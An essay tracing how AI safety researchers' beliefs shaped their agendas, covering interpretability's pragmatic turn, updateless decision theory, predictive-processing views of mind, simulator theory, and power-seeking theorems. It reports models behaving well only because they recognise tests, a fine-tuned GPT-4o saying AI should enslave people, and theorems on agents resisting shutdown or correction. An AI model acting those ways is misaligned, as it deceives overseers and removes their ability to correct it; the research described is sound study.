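The results were much less convincing as a complete explanation. In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When researchers replaced GPT-4's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the reconstruction left out a lot. Larger autoencoders also split one feature into several narrower ones, which makes it unclear which of them, if any, are the network's basic units. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's team reported that autoencoders did worse at detecting harmful requests than simple probes, which are small classifiers trained on labeled examples of a network's activity. The team then gave autoencoders a lower priority.

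### The change of direction in 2025

In December 2025 the same team announced a wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether general AI goes well. It would measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which stand in for those problems and can be tested now. The team recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or training a probe, and designing new ones only when those fail. It still allowed curiosity-driven research but recommended a time limit, because researchers can spend too long on unproductive tangents.

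Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for dangerous behavior, the model often recognized that it was in a test, so its good behavior might have meant little. The researchers found directions associated with that recognition, suppressed them, and checked whether the model behaved worse. This technique, known as steering, didn't require them to understand the rest of the network.

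Nanda had already given up on fully understanding a model. In a 2025 interview he said the idea "hasn't really panned out".

He thought networks were too messy for anyone to give the robust guarantees some people want. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, summarized him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world. This is a fair argument against demanding a plan for every project. But Newton and Darwin could check their theories against observations long before anyone knew how they would be useful, and a proxy task can provide a similar check.

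Researchers found features and circuits, and steering depends on features being directions, so the evidence did not simply override Olah's prior. Nanda himself still describes the work as "the biology of neural networks". But the further belief that enough effort would explain a whole network lost support. Hubinger had reported in 2019 that this belief was one of the biggest differences between Olah and other people in AI safety.

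In 2021 Olah also described what researchers could fall back on if they never fully understood a powerful system. They might understand one part of it well enough to tell whether it was being manipulative, or at least catch some problems before release. The new priorities of Nanda's team at DeepMind are close to those fallbacks. The team has moved further from Olah's standard of evidence, since it now gives much more weight to whether a finding is useful. It is one of the better examples of an agenda changing along with a belief.

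### Why others joined

Olah's beliefs explain his own choice better than they explain the growth of the field. According to Wiblin, mechanistic interpretability went from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from more than a dozen organizations, including companies, universities and the mentoring program MATS. Many of these researchers may have entered the field to follow a mentor or take a job. Nanda, for instance, worked under Olah at Anthropic before he led the interpretability team at DeepMind.

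Olah himself appealed to researchers' career interests. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* records his hope of recruiting neuroscientists and systems biologists, who he thought could get funding, run experiments more easily and find plenty of publishable results. He expected interpretability to attract machine learning researchers who lacked the computing power to train large models. He had also helped found the journal *Distill*, partly so that this kind of work would earn academic credit. Researchers could be drawn by any of these benefits without holding a particular belief about what networks contain, though Olah also expected the work to appeal to people with traditional scientific values.

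In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had produced little of practical use, because complex systems rarely reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They recommended starting with patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists predict storms without tracking individual molecules. Olah had also hoped to study larger structures, but he wanted to build up to them from circuits, so that claims about them could be checked the way biologists can check a theory about a tissue by examining its cells.

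If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about the results, success alone can't explain the field's popularity. Mentors and money may help explain it, but so may the prior, since someone convinced that networks have a readable structure would keep looking for it despite years of disappointment.

*Mechanistic?* (2024), by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gives a more direct account of how the field grew. Language processing researchers were already studying the insides of language models when a separate community formed around the word "mechanistic". In its strict technical sense, the word refers to claims about causes, but people also use it to mean that community's work. Some researchers from the older tradition later adopted the label.

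The field's growth is a poor measure of how many people came to share Olah's beliefs, because some of it came from people renaming work they already did. The older community also thought the insides of networks were worth studying, but much of it had no particular interest in alignment, which weakens the link between that belief and the alignment agenda. For a newcomer choosing between the two communities, the people they knew and the programs that would take them could easily have mattered more than what they believed about neural networks.

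## Wei Dai, Jan Kulveit and janus: three views of the self

Beliefs about the self have played little part in the careers described so far, but they matter more in the work of three people who took up unusual problems outside the largest research groups. Wei Dai wondered what you should expect, and do, if someone could copy you like a computer program. Jan Kulveit thinks of a mind as a group of parts that often disagree. The pseudonymous writer janus argued that people had confused language models with the characters in the models' text.

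### Dai: a self that can be copied

In September 1997, Dai posted a puzzle to a mailing list about future technology. You take a sleeping pill, and an experimenter flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the experimenter makes an exact duplicate of you and wakes you both in identical rooms. If it lands tails, you wake up with no duplicate. What is the probability that you are the duplicate, and what is the probability that the coin landed heads?

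Dai saw two possible sets of answers. If you start from the coin, heads has a probability of 1/2, and you are equally likely to be either person if it landed heads, so the probability that you are the duplicate is 1/4. If you instead treat the three people who might be waking up as equally likely, you are the duplicate with probability 1/3 and the coin landed heads with probability 2/3. Yudkowsky replied the next day in favor of starting from the coin, because you learn nothing new about the coin by waking up.

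Dai kept returning to such questions, and in January 1998 he started a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. If they do, you might have copies in many of them. He eventually approached the problem through decisions, because gamblers had first developed probability theory to choose bets.

Suppose you and an exact copy of you are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma in separate cells, and each of you cares only about your own sentence. The table gives your sentence, using numbers from a related puzzle by Dai (2002).

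| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 year | 10 years |
| You defect | 3 months | 5 years |

The usual argument is that if the copy's choice is fixed, you get a shorter sentence by defecting, whatever that choice is. But the copy reasons the same way, so you both defect and get five years each. Under Dai's later theory, you can't treat the copy's choice as fixed, because you are both running the same program on the same input and your answers must match. The only possible outcomes are one year each or five years each, so you should cooperate.

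The copy need not be exact. If its choice matches yours with probability *p*, you can expect *p* + 10(1 − *p*) years if you cooperate and 5*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) if you defect, so cooperating is better when *p* is above about 71 percent.

Dai reasoned differently in 2002. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma from that year, the two prisoners have forgotten which of them they are. He noticed that a prisoner who identified with both would cooperate, and he counted this against identifying with both because it contradicted intuition. So he took copies seriously long before he reached the more specific belief, during his research, that you should choose for all of them at once.

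### Choosing a policy instead of an act

In August 2009 Dai set out his theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision program. The program receives all its memories and sensory data as input and has to return an output. Dai treated the universe as a larger program that runs this one, perhaps in many places. Choosing an output therefore means choosing what happens everywhere the program receives that input.

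People came to call this updateless decision theory, because the agent does not discard possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Dai illustrated it with the counterfactual mugging problem, in which a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100, and if it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and you have to decide whether to pay.

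Paying is far better than refusing if you are choosing a policy for both ways the coin could land, even though as a single act it costs you $100 and gains you nothing.

| Policy | Money after heads | Money after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents following either of the two most common decision theories would refuse at this point, although they would have agreed to pay if asked before the flip. This matters for AI safety because an agent that expects to abandon a good plan has a reason to rewrite its own code, which is risky.

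Dai's first version still chose an output for one input at a time, which causes trouble when copies need to do different things. Suppose two copies of you wake in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one says "red" and the other says "blue". The copy in room 1 cannot tell which color is better without knowing what the program says in room 2, and the copy in room 2 has the same difficulty. In February 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent first chooses a complete plan *f*, which assigns an output to every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a plan as

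EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*),

where M(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the world has the history *E* if the agent follows the plan. Two of the four plans for the rooms win the prize. Since both copies run the same program, they break the tie in the same way and carry out the same plan.

*another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) includes the line "You're all your copies at once." But perhaps this reasoning doesn't require a view of the self. A commenter on Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) objected that an engineer who wires two robot arms to identical controllers already treats them as one thing to control. This is a good point about the prisoners, but it is less convincing for counterfactual mugging, where the second "arm" exists only in a possibility that did not happen.

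In the same discussion, Dai said his interest was mostly philosophical and he had written the 1997 puzzle when he had "no interest in AI at all". He was remembering this fifteen years later and may have overstated it, since *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a post called "tunneling through the Singularity" four days after the puzzle. But the puzzle does not mention AI and appeared almost twelve years before the theory. Few researchers have left such clear evidence that the philosophical question came first. Dai was also a cryptographer who had been applying game theory to problems such as junk mail, which may explain why he turned a puzzle about identity into one about strategy.

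Dai has since become unsure that the theory is on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he lists open problems, some of which concern the self. You might strongly prefer that your copy go to prison instead of you, but the theory implicitly assumes that an agent has no such preferences. It also assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people cannot do. Dai mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it.

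### Kulveit: a self made of parts

Kulveit set out his view of the mind in December 2018, in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, which draws on a neuroscience theory called predictive processing. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives from the eyes. Higher levels predict the signals from lower levels, and the lower levels send back only the errors. In an older view of perception, the brain instead turns incoming signals into more and more abstract descriptions.

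A more controversial extension, called active inference, explains action in the same way. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), Kulveit used the example of expecting to hold a cup of tea. If your hand is empty, you can remove the error by changing your expectation or by picking up the cup. Removing errors would by itself give you little reason to do anything except make your surroundings predictable. Supporters reply that evolution fixed some predictions, such as a normal body temperature. You can't change that prediction when you are cold, so you have to warm up. Over time you learn to expect to be wearing a sweater outdoors, and this expectation works as a goal.

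If this is right, beliefs and goals are very hard to separate. Someone who firmly expects to fail may act in ways that cause failure, and an AI that learned people's goals from their behavior might infer that this person wanted to fail.

Kulveit also suspects that different parts of the mind track different things, such as hunger or social status. Each part might have consistent preferences even though the person does not. Suppose three parts of Tom's mind decide by majority vote how he spends the evening.

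| Part of Tom | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be healthy | Gym | Party | Sofa |
| Wants to be popular | Party | Sofa | Gym |
| Wants some quiet | Sofa | Gym | Party |

The parts of Tom prefer the gym to the party by two votes to one, the party to the sofa, and the sofa to the gym. His preferences go in a circle, so no utility function fits them. An AI built to help him could ask him to choose between two options and then offer him the third. The third would always win, so the AI could get any answer by choosing which option to offer last. Kulveit raised this kind of worry about methods in which an AI asks people what they want, because the AI can decide which part of a conflicted person gets heard.

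A commenter accepted that minds may have parts but did not see what predictive processing added. They also thought it would be good news if a mind were a collection of agents, each with a utility function, since dividing things fairly among them should not be too hard. The doubt about predictive processing weakens the link between Kulveit's neuroscience and his agenda. Kulveit had partly conceded this in advance, writing that he had no formal training in neuroscience and trusted the usefulness of his research questions more than the details of his model.

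Kulveit later co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, and in November 2024 he published an essay on what he calls hierarchical agency. A company can have goals, and so can its employees. Game theory describes how companies deal with each other, or how employees do, but it is much less useful for describing the relation between a whole and its parts. Kulveit wants mathematics that can describe, for instance, a faction taking over a company or a company exploiting its staff. This is close to the subsystem problem in embedded agency, except that he is also interested in the larger systems that people and AIs form together. In 2025 he and several colleagues argued that people could gradually lose control of economies and states that no longer needed their labor, even if no AI tried to seize power.

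The 2018 post presents the belief and the research questions together, so we can't tell from it which came first. Kulveit says he wrote it partly out of annoyance with colleagues who treated the mind as a unified whole maximizing a utility function, which suggests he had disagreed with them for a while. He also credits the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and a team at a research camp, so other people may have given him both the belief and the questions. His work on hierarchical agency came years after the post, but he had also worked on complex systems as a physicist, and he told Filan that alignment would be easier with something like a "physics of intelligent systems". A physicist used to studying how large systems arise from small parts might have chosen this agenda without any particular theory of the brain.

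### janus: a self that is a character

According to *preface to simulacra and simulators*, written by a former housemate, janus was doing amateur research in optics when an old school friend introduced them to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. Janus spent hundreds of hours with it and published the essay "Simulators" in September 2022. As Scott Alexander explains in *Janus' Simulators*, earlier writers on AI safety had discussed agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out commands and oracles that answer questions, but janus argued that GPT-3 was none of these.

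GPT-3 was a base model, meaning OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of a text. Given the start of a crime story, it might write lines for both a detective who wants to catch a smuggler and the smuggler who wants to escape. It makes little sense to ask which character the network agrees with. Janus called the network a simulator and the characters simulacra, and compared the network to the laws of physics, which apply equally to people and rocks, regardless of anyone's aims.

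Unlike an oracle, a good simulator should become less accurate after a mistake. Suppose a model is continuing a list of quiz answers whose writer is either careful, with 5 percent of answers wrong, or careless, with 50 percent wrong. If there is an 80 percent chance that the writer is careful, an accurate predictor should produce a wrong answer 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 14 percent of the time. If the first answer is wrong, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 20 to 71 percent, and the next answer should be wrong 37 percent of the time.

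Janus also argued against describing the network as an agent whose goal is to predict text. Such an agent would try to make text easier to predict, and nothing in GPT-3's training rewarded this, because its predictions never affected which text it saw next. In a 2023 paper, Kulveit and colleagues identified this missing feedback as the main difference between language models and brains. When you move your hand, what you see changes immediately. They pointed out that language models already affect the world through their users, and asked what would happen if those effects fed back into training more quickly.

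Janus used the simulator view to write better prompts. GPT-3 sorted a list of numbers more accurately when the prompt looked like a programming tutorial, where a correctly sorted list would normally come next. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) took up the safety questions in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, asking how people could safely get useful work out of a model that predicts the world. A model prompted for a brilliant alignment paper from the distant future, for example, might predict that a hostile AI wrote the paper, and then write what that AI would have written.

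### Was the simulator view a prior?

Janus seems to have learned this view by using GPT-3, which would make it a finding rather than a philosophical prior. Their essay supports this objection. They had experimented with earlier text generators without asking what would happen if such systems kept improving, which they called a "huge mistake". They had also assumed that rich simulations of people would arrive only after superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers, who had also seen what GPT-3 could do, compared it in 2020 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents.

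Still, other people saw the same model and described it differently. OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 mainly on questions with correct answers, and many alignment researchers kept looking for its goals. Janus had no professional stake in either approach and, according to the preface, greatly enjoyed the strangeness of what the model wrote. Kulveit thinks that much of the simulator view reinvents predictive processing under new names, so someone could have held a version of it before GPT-3 existed, but there is no evidence that janus did. The objection therefore mostly succeeds in janus's case, although the same view could have been a prior for a newcomer who read "Simulators" before choosing what to study.

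### Personas and Claude's constitution

Companies soon began offering the public mainly chat models trained with RLHF, which rewards a model for behaving as one stable, helpful character. That training made some of janus's earlier ideas less useful, and janus turned to the personalities and welfare of chat models.

Experiments have since given some support to the idea that training shapes a character. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it did not mention to the user. The model then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave people. This almost never happened when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, but only the undisclosed flaws suggested a malicious author.

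In January 2026, researchers working with Anthropic compared hundreds of characters inside three open models. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual assistant. Emotional conversations and conversations about the model's own nature tended to move a model away from that assistant. When the researchers limited this movement, the models gave fewer harmful answers to users who had asked them to play a harmful character.

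The next month Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic proposed that a network learns many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them. They left open whether the network might also have goals that belong to none of its characters. This matters a lot for safety, because a well-behaved character would offer little protection if the network had other goals.

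Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. The philosopher Amanda Askell was its main author, and Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature and identity. It mostly explains values and the reasons for them and sets few strict rules, partly because training Claude to follow such rules might affect its character. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help, even when that did not serve the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping people. The constitution compares Claude to an actor who can play many parts while keeping the same values. It also encourages Claude to think about memory and continuity without assuming that they mean what they do for a human.

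Part of the advice resembles Dai's contrast between acts and policies. Many people may send Claude the same message for different reasons, so Anthropic suggests imagining all of them and choosing the response that would be best overall. It also warns that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so their mistakes add up. Neither point requires updateless decision theory, and a company that runs many copies of one program would probably have noticed both anyway.

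A belief about the self probably did not lead Askell to this work. Her doctorate was on the ethics of worlds containing infinitely many people, which has little to do with personal identity. She was the lead author of Anthropic's 2021 paper on a general language assistant, in which a prompt containing sample conversations was enough to make a base model act as a helpful assistant. Anthropic was thus creating characters after GPT-3 but before "Simulators" appeared. It needed someone to think carefully about what a good character would be, which explains a philosopher's role there better than any earlier view about the self.

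## Alex Turner and Richard Ngo: changed beliefs and changed agendas

Alex Turner and Richard Ngo both changed their beliefs about intelligence and their research, in opposite directions. Turner started with theorems about ideal agents, then experimented on trained neural networks. Ngo doubted that theories of ideal agents would help much, worked at two AI companies, and then took up agent foundations. We can therefore use their careers to check whether a researcher's agenda changes when a belief does.

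### Turner's theorems about power

As a doctoral student at Oregon State University, Turner first worked on side effects, such as the cleaning robot knocking over a vase in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so Turner proposed penalizing any action that changed how well the robot could achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies whether the robot loses options by breaking things or gains them by taking over the building. He then asked when an agent would have a reason to gain options.

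Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their formula, the power of being in a state *s* is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can expect if it starts in *s* and acts perfectly, with later rewards discounted, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, weights later rewards relative to immediate ones. The average is over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front turns a total into a reward per step.

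Suppose a delivery robot can let its owner switch it off, or stay on and then settle permanently at the depot, the shop or the station. That makes four final outcomes. If the reward for each is drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best outcome requires staying on three times in four. A robot that cares only about where it ends up will therefore resist being switched off under most reward functions. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would resist under 99% of them.

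The robot also has more power if it stays on. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three outcomes is worth 3/4 on average, while being switched off is worth 1/2.

The theorem holds without random rewards. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest number in 6 of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in 18. But a robot that cares only about the next moment has no tendency to avoid being switched off, because each of its two actions leads to just one next state.

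Some AI researchers had dismissed the fear of power-seeking machines as a habit of imagining machines as people. The theorem is a good answer to that, since the robot needs no humanlike drive for power or fear of death. It is much weaker as a forecast, because it counts reward functions and engineers don't choose those at random. If they give the highest reward to being switched off, the robot will let them switch it off. The theorem also describes perfect behavior, which no trained system achieves. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when AI might seek power on a large scale, and hoped that later work would extend the theory to real systems. Turner (2022) went further in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, writing that because most possible goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction".

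Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of perfect behavior in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found that the tendency to seek power depends on whether changing an agent's goal can redirect it to different outcomes. For a robot that always picks the outcome with the lowest reward, that outcome is also behind the "stay on" action three times in four, so the robot resists being switched off just as often. A robot that switches itself off whatever its reward function has no such tendency, because changing its goal cannot redirect it.

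The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that results like these do not make it likely that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. By then Turner had serious doubts of his own.

### Reward as a cause of habits

Turner's doubts first appear in a September 2021 interview, where he told Filan that "objective maximization seems like an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from a powerful AI. He gave his own power paper as a reason, arguing that if an agent that maximizes over outcomes tends to seek power, people should not try to build one. He was questioning maximization as a design, but had not yet denied that training would produce it.

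He denied that in July 2022, a month after submitting his thesis, in an essay called "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target". Researchers often assumed that an agent trained with rewards would come to want reward, as AIXI does. Turner replied that reward is part of the training procedure and need not be anything the trained network thinks about. In one of the simplest training methods, the change to a network's weights θ after an action is

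Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gave to the action *a* in the situation *s*, R is the reward that followed, and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. A large reward makes the network more inclined to do what it just did.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each piece of litter it puts in a bin, and a button behind a panel would give it 100 points. AIXI would plan to press the button as soon as it had a hypothesis that included the button. The trained robot has never pressed the button, so those 100 points have never changed its weights. Training has strengthened whatever computations led it to pick up litter, such as noticing a wrapper and reaching for it. If the robot had pressed the button by accident during training, the outcome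 could have been very different.

The argument shows that training a model on reward doesn't automatically make it want reward. A model that understands how people train it could still learn to aim for reward, but the argument removes a step that Turner had relied on. He later said that the first power paper makes this mistake "super strongly", and he added disclaimers to it. He was still proud of the mathematics, but he hesitated to publicize the second paper because he thought it would reinforce a misguided way of worrying about AI.

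### Shard theory

Turner developed an alternative with Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher. They started from people, the only beings known to have human values. Genes can make sugar taste rewarding, but they can hardly contain a description of friendship or honesty, so people must learn most of their values. In their example, a baby tastes juice and its brain strengthens the computations that led to the taste. Over time these grow into a shard, a set of learned computations that activates in certain situations and steers behavior toward certain results. The juice shard might at first only make the baby reach for a cup in view, and later make the child plan a trip to the kitchen.

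A mind with many shards need not have one fixed ranking of outcomes. Suppose that seeing juice activates a child's juice shard with a strength of 3, and that a shard for pleasing parents has a strength of 5 when a parent is nearby and 1 otherwise. The child drinks the juice when alone but leaves it when a parent is in the room, even if the parent would find out and be equally displeased either way. Like Jan Kulveit, Turner and Pope saw a person as made of parts that compete and bargain, though they derived the parts from reinforcement learning rather than predictive processing.

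This suggested that if a person can value their family without maximizing anything, perhaps an AI can too. Designers would then need to understand which shards a given training process produces and make sure that the ones for caring about people form early and survive, but they would not need to find a reward function that is safe to maximize.

Ngo complained that shard theory mostly restates a default view of neural networks. He thought anyone who had trained them already expected them to learn a bundle of habits and heuristics that apply in different situations. His complaint about novelty is fair, since "many learned influences compete" rules out very little. But the theory was still a large change in belief for Turner, who had spent years on theorems about agents that perfectly maximize one reward function.

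### Turner's experiments

Turner next studied what trained networks learn. In 2023 he and several colleagues examined a network that another group had trained to guide a simulated mouse through mazes to cheese. During training the cheese had always been in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how close the mouse came to the cheese along the way. The team found units in the network that tracked the cheese's location. By changing a single number in the network's activity, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose.

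The mouse behaved as though it had two goals that guided it in different circumstances, roughly as shard theory predicts. Ngo's default view predicts this equally well, so the experiment is better evidence against the idea that the network had learned to seek reward than it is for shard theory.

The group then tried the same kind of intervention on the language model GPT-2. They recorded its activity on the words "Love" and "Hate", then added the difference to its activity as it continued an angry sentence, which made the continuation affectionate. This was an early version of the steering that interpretability researchers now use to test models for hidden behavior. At Google DeepMind, Turner then worked on methods to control which part of a network learns a given ability, so that engineers can later remove it. All of this work follows from the idea that reward and data shape a network piece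 by piece.

Turner's beliefs changed before his agenda did, at least in outline. He expressed doubts in 2021, rejected the idea that reward is the optimization target in July 2022, and began publishing the experiments in 2023. He also moved to experiments despite having trained in theory. But he finished his doctorate in June 2022 and would have had to choose a new project that summer anyway, and some of his new collaborators were junior researchers who could run experiments quickly.

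Turner also had a reason to leave his work on power-seeking that did not depend on shard theory. In a retrospective on his doctorate, he wished he had stopped that work sooner and partly blamed social pressures for keeping him there. When a colleague asked why, he asked her to imagine people one day saying that alignment might not have been solved without it, which he thought didn't sound like something that would actually happen. A researcher can doubt that a theorem will be useful while still accepting all its assumptions. Such doubts explain why he might have left the theory of power, but his new view of reward better explains why he went on to study how training shapes a network. That new view probably also affected how worried he was. By September 2024 he said he no longer felt so gloomy about the technical problem of alignment.

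### Ngo's essay of 2018

Ngo's essay on realism about rationality grew out of an argument with a friend about morality. Ngo had said people can live with some contradictions in their moral preferences, because evolution gave them a jumble of intuitions. The friend said this was like intuiting that 51 is prime and accepting it as an axiom. The friend thought such a contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if he had a much larger brain. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still be "weirdly modular like humans are".

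He concluded that they differed in a general attitude, which he described by listing nine ideas that it makes seem natural:

- A simple and powerful theory describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general. (Ngo did not count AIXI, for the same reason that he would not call physics a simple theory of biology.)
- There is an ideal decision theory.
- Artificial general intelligence will very likely be an agent.
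- Turing machines, which are abstract computers, and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, are fundamental to the theory of knowledge.
- Given certain evidence, there is an objectively right degree of confidence in a claim, even for a thinker with limited computing power.
- Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to people. It implies that ideal reasoners who start with the same beliefs, and know each other's current opinions, cannot go on disagreeing.
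- Morality is much like mathematics, in that some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct.
- It makes sense to define what humanity wants as the result of an idealized process of reflection, and the result would not depend much on arbitrary details of the process.
- Contradictory preferences or beliefs are very bad, even if there is no clear way for them to cause harm.

Ngo didn't claim that all nine claims were false. He thought mathematics had described the world well, but expected it to do worse on intelligence than that record would suggest. His main reason was that every known example of intelligence (human brains, animal brains and neural networks) is messy. He also cited Paul Christiano's view that reflexes, not conscious deliberation, drive behavior. If that is right, describing a mind as a set of beliefs and goals may work for people in daily life but fail badly for a far smarter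 mind.

He wrote that his skepticism about agent foundations was "closely tied to" his skepticism about this attitude. He made this connection between a philosophical belief and a judgment about an agenda in the same year that he joined DeepMind, so the evidence doesn't depend on later recollection. He added that he could imagine coming to agree with the realists.

### The replies

Vanessa Kosoy, whose own agenda depends on a mathematical theory of intelligence, defended the idea at length. She argued that evolutionary fitness was a poor example for Ngo, because biologists do have mathematical theories of evolution, even though nobody can calculate a particular animal's fitness from its traits. Similarly, the physics of planets can explain which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely, though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. She likened the human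 brain to Africa, because it is one arbitrary case among a vast number of possible minds.

Ngo answered that a theory of evolution can be true without helping anyone build a better bird. It might predict that species evolve faster when predators are present. A similar theory of AI might predict that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them, but knowing this would do little to make a system safe.

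Kosoy preferred the example of cryptography. People used codes for thousands of years with almost no theory, and someone in the 1960s could easily have thought the subject too messy to have one. Cryptographers have since shown that many different protocols are secure if a few unproved conjectures are true. She also argued that the theory you need depends on the danger, such as mechanics if an aircraft might break apart or chemistry if its fuel might explode. She traced the danger from AI to a very general fact about optimization, that pursuing any imperfect measure hard enough pulls it away from what people wanted it to measure. She thought such a general danger called for an equally general theory.

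Cryptography is a good example of a field where theory came late and became essential. But cryptographers write the protocols they analyze, whereas nobody writes the algorithms inside a neural network.

Another commenter, who had once agreed with Kosoy, said the essay had caused "a crisis of faith". The commenter pointed out that the faster known methods for multiplying large matrices are more complicated than the schoolbook method, and the fastest are more complicated still, and suggested that good algorithms for thinking might follow the same pattern. Kosoy replied that there could still be a simple theory of how speed trades off against complexity.

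Others doubted that the essay had found the real disagreement. They discussed whether realism was a "crux", a belief that would change your conclusion if it changed. Abram Demski, then at MIRI, said it was not one for him. He thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, but that MIRI's research was worth doing anyway. Biologists study fitness although it is messy, and without the theory of evolution they could not explain why living things resemble each other. He also suspected that the essay had made the discussion worse.

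Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the first power paper, thought he and Demski disagreed about precision. People build complicated things in layers, and each layer has to be reliable enough that people working above it can ignore it. A programmer who adds two numbers doesn't think about transistors. If a theory is only roughly right, people can use it for things one step away, as managers use theories of management, but errors accumulate as they build further on it. A theory that holds 90 percent of the time at each step would hold about 35 percent of the time over ten. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* reconstructs Shah's case from three premises: rough theories do not support several layers, real AI systems are several layers away from MIRI's theories, and those theories will always be rough. On this reading, Shah doubted that a theory would help even if people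 found one, which differs from Ngo's doubt that there was one to find.

Shah first called this a crux, then took it back. He wrote that changing his mind would be a significant update but would not make him think extra work at MIRI was more valuable than the alternatives.

Daniel Filan gave nearly the opposite answer. He expected a theory of reasoning with limited resources to be about as neat as the theory of electromagnetism. He said that if he learned this was wrong, he would be less interested in AIXI and learning theory and more interested in studying deep learning by experiment. Of the three researchers who considered what they would do if they changed their minds about roughly this belief, only Filan said it would clearly redirect his research. Their predictions about themselves may be wrong, but they suggest that realism about rationality matters a great deal to some people's choice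 of agenda and very little to others'.

Ngo accepted part of Demski's criticism. By 2020 he thought the core disagreement was about how much we can learn from the limiting case of perfect intelligence about the AI systems we should worry about. He pointed out that one animal can be fitter than another, but that "perfect fitness" makes no sense. He suspected that perfect rationality might not make sense either, so he preferred to study how real intelligence works and build a theory from that.

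### Ngo's reversal

Ngo has said that he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations during his first five years in AI safety. He worked as a research engineer at DeepMind, studied for a doctorate in philosophy, and then worked on forecasting and AI governance at OpenAI. He took up agent foundations in about 2024, the year he left the company.

In a later comment on his own essay, he wrote that his position had changed "dramatically" and that he now basically endorsed something very close to realism about rationality. He thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He has also turned against his main argument of 2018. When a commenter in 2026 suggested that intelligence was too complicated for theories like those of physics, he asked whether people before Newton or Darwin would have thought the same about motion or life. A subject nobody understands looks messy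 whether or not it is, and he said that betting it really is messy has been a terrible bet in many fields, though not all.

This is a good reply to his younger self, but it mainly removes a reason for doubt. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, while most people who looked for a simple theory where there was none are forgotten.

Ngo did not adopt everything on his list. In October 2024 he published an essay on why he was not a Bayesian, and the following year he called for a theory of agency that would apply equally to a person, the parts of a person's mind, and a company. This is close to Kulveit's interest in wholes and parts, and it leaves room for the modular superintelligence Ngo had imagined in 2018. He now believes a deep theory exists, but he doesn't think expected utility and Bayes's rule already provide most of it.

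### How much the change of belief explains

Several common explanations don't fit Ngo's move well. He says he lacks a strong mathematical background. He thinks general AI is much closer than it was, which would usually be a reason to work on existing systems. He also left a well-known company for a small, unfashionable field. Money may have mattered by giving him the freedom to choose, since he has implied that he is independently wealthy.

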